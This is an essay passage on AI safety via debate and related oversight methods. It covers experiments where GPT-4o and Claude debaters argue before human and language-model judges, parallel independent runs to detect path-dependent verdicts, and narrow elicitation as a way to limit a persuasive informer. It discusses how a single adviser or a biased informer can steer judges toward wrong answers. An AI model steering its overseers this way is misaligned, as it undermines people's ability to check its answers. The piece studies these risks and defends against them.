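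A judge can also miss what a debate reveals. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies can give one side an advantage with human judges. It points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes the flaw.

Finally, the debaters don't word the question themselves, and neither gains anything by showing that it has no answer. If they debated whether miasma was present at the party, one would defend "yes" and the other "no". A third informer might have said that the answer depends on how the word "miasma" refers.

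Experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging on factual questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was only about 5 points, which could be chance.

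The experiment also shows that a single adviser can lead judges away from the right answer. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end. Debates had no single adviser, so the closest comparison covers all judges who started out right. Depending on their initial confidence, 12% to 20% of them abandoned the right answer after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after a session with a single adviser, who argued for the truth about half the time.

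Carro and colleagues used harder questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6% is 53 of 92 judges, which is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. When language models were the judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, though that decline could be chance. A developer who replaced human judges with weaker AI systems could therefore not count on the benefit.

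These experiments measure accuracy, which nobody can measure on the question of whether the aliens matter. A researcher could instead check whether debate narrows the range of verdicts, by having several teams each run their own debate on the same moral question before similar judges and then comparing the results. In the conspiracy experiments, conversations for and against a theory left two similar groups about 26 points apart. If the judges of separate debates ended up much closer together than that, it would be good evidence that debate limits what an informer can do. But judges might also agree because every debate left them equally unsure.

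### Drawing lots and repeating the course

The simplest way to stop an informer from choosing the order of the lessons is to randomize it. The philosophy teacher could toss a coin to decide which case to teach first, though her pupil's verdict would then depend on the coin. Similarly, a briefing that all sides accept, like those in deliberative polls, limits what any one side can gain through the selection and wording of information, though all its readers are still informed along the same path.

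Repeating the course can show how much the path matters. Suppose ten informers who have never spoken to one another each design a course on whether the aliens matter, and each teaches it to a different person from a group of very similar people. Seven of the ten learners say yes. The best estimate is that 70% of such courses lead to yes, but with only ten runs the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The split is enough to show that the verdict is path-dependent, assuming the learners really are alike. Simulated copies of one person could replace the learners if the simulations were good enough.

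If all ten runs end in yes, the result looks much more conclusive than it is. Even if one course in four led to no, all ten runs would still end in yes about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one course in a hundred leads to no, the organizers would need 299 runs that all ended in yes.

The runs also have to be independent. Informers who went to the same universities or used the same AI system will tend to make the same choices. If the correlation between any two verdicts is 0.3, ten runs carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. In the extreme case, every informer shares a slant that always produces a yes. The runs would then all agree, just as they would if every good course of informing really led to yes, so adding more runs would not help anyone tell the two cases apart. The organizers would need informers with different training, different methods and,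 if possible, opposite interests.

Even perfect agreement among independent informers would show only that the courses in the sample lead to the same verdict. All ten informers might have used the same wording of the question, or left out an argument nobody has thought of yet. The learners might also share a weakness that every course triggers.

Parallel runs protect well against a single dishonest informer. If one of the ten works for the mining company, he can change the reported share by at most ten percentage points. That protection disappears if the informers or the learners confer before giving their verdicts, because he could then influence the others.

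Carro and colleagues found some support for keeping judgements separate. When they combined the separate verdicts of people who had read the same debate into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people discussed the debate with one another, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Discussion had a worse effect on panels made up of copies of one language model, where a judge in the minority was much more likely than one in the majority to change its answer. Judges who were alone in being right changed their answers somewhat more often than those who were alone in being wrong, while the reverse was true in panels of different models.

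### Asking questions that need no instruction

An informer has the most power when the asker has to learn something before she can understand the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore focus on what they call narrow elicitation, in which the system answers only questions that she already understands and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. The system doesn't have to teach her new concepts or settle borderline cases.

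Most of these questions concern why things look the way they do. Suppose the asker sees a video of a man who seems healthy and content. She wants to know whether he looks that way because he has been living normally, or because someone pointed the camera at a film, hired an actor, or put tiny computers in his brain. If the ordinary explanation is false, she only needs to be told that, not how the computers work.

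Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to a chair. If someone secretly swapped it for an identical one, philosophers might argue over what "the same chair" means, especially if the swap happened one small piece at a time. But it is plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, people might disagree about whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry. The asker can avoid that argument by asking whether the object grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the machine did anything.

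This works well in the party example. "Was miasma present?" has two defensible answers, but there is only one to "Did the illness pass from one guest to another?", which an asker who has never heard of germs can understand. If the answer is yes, she knows to keep the sick guests away from the others, which may be all she needed to know.

The committee could check on the company by asking narrow questions. Members would need a long course of instruction to judge whether the aliens matter morally, but not to understand how many presentations the company compared before it chose this one. They could use that number to decide how much weight to give their own approval. They could also ask how many other committees had seen a different presentation and voted against the mine. An honest system could answer both questions without having to identify manipulation.

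Someone still has to choose the questions, and an informer could suggest ones whose true answers all favor the same side. The members could reduce this risk by writing their questions before meeting the company, or by letting its opponents write half of them.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that narrow answers may be enough because the hard questions can wait. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to learn, later generations can decide what is valuable. That makes sense for questions that nobody has to answer yet. But if the mine would destroy the only place where the aliens live, and the company wants to start digging this year, the committee can leave the decision to wiser successors only by refusing permission now.
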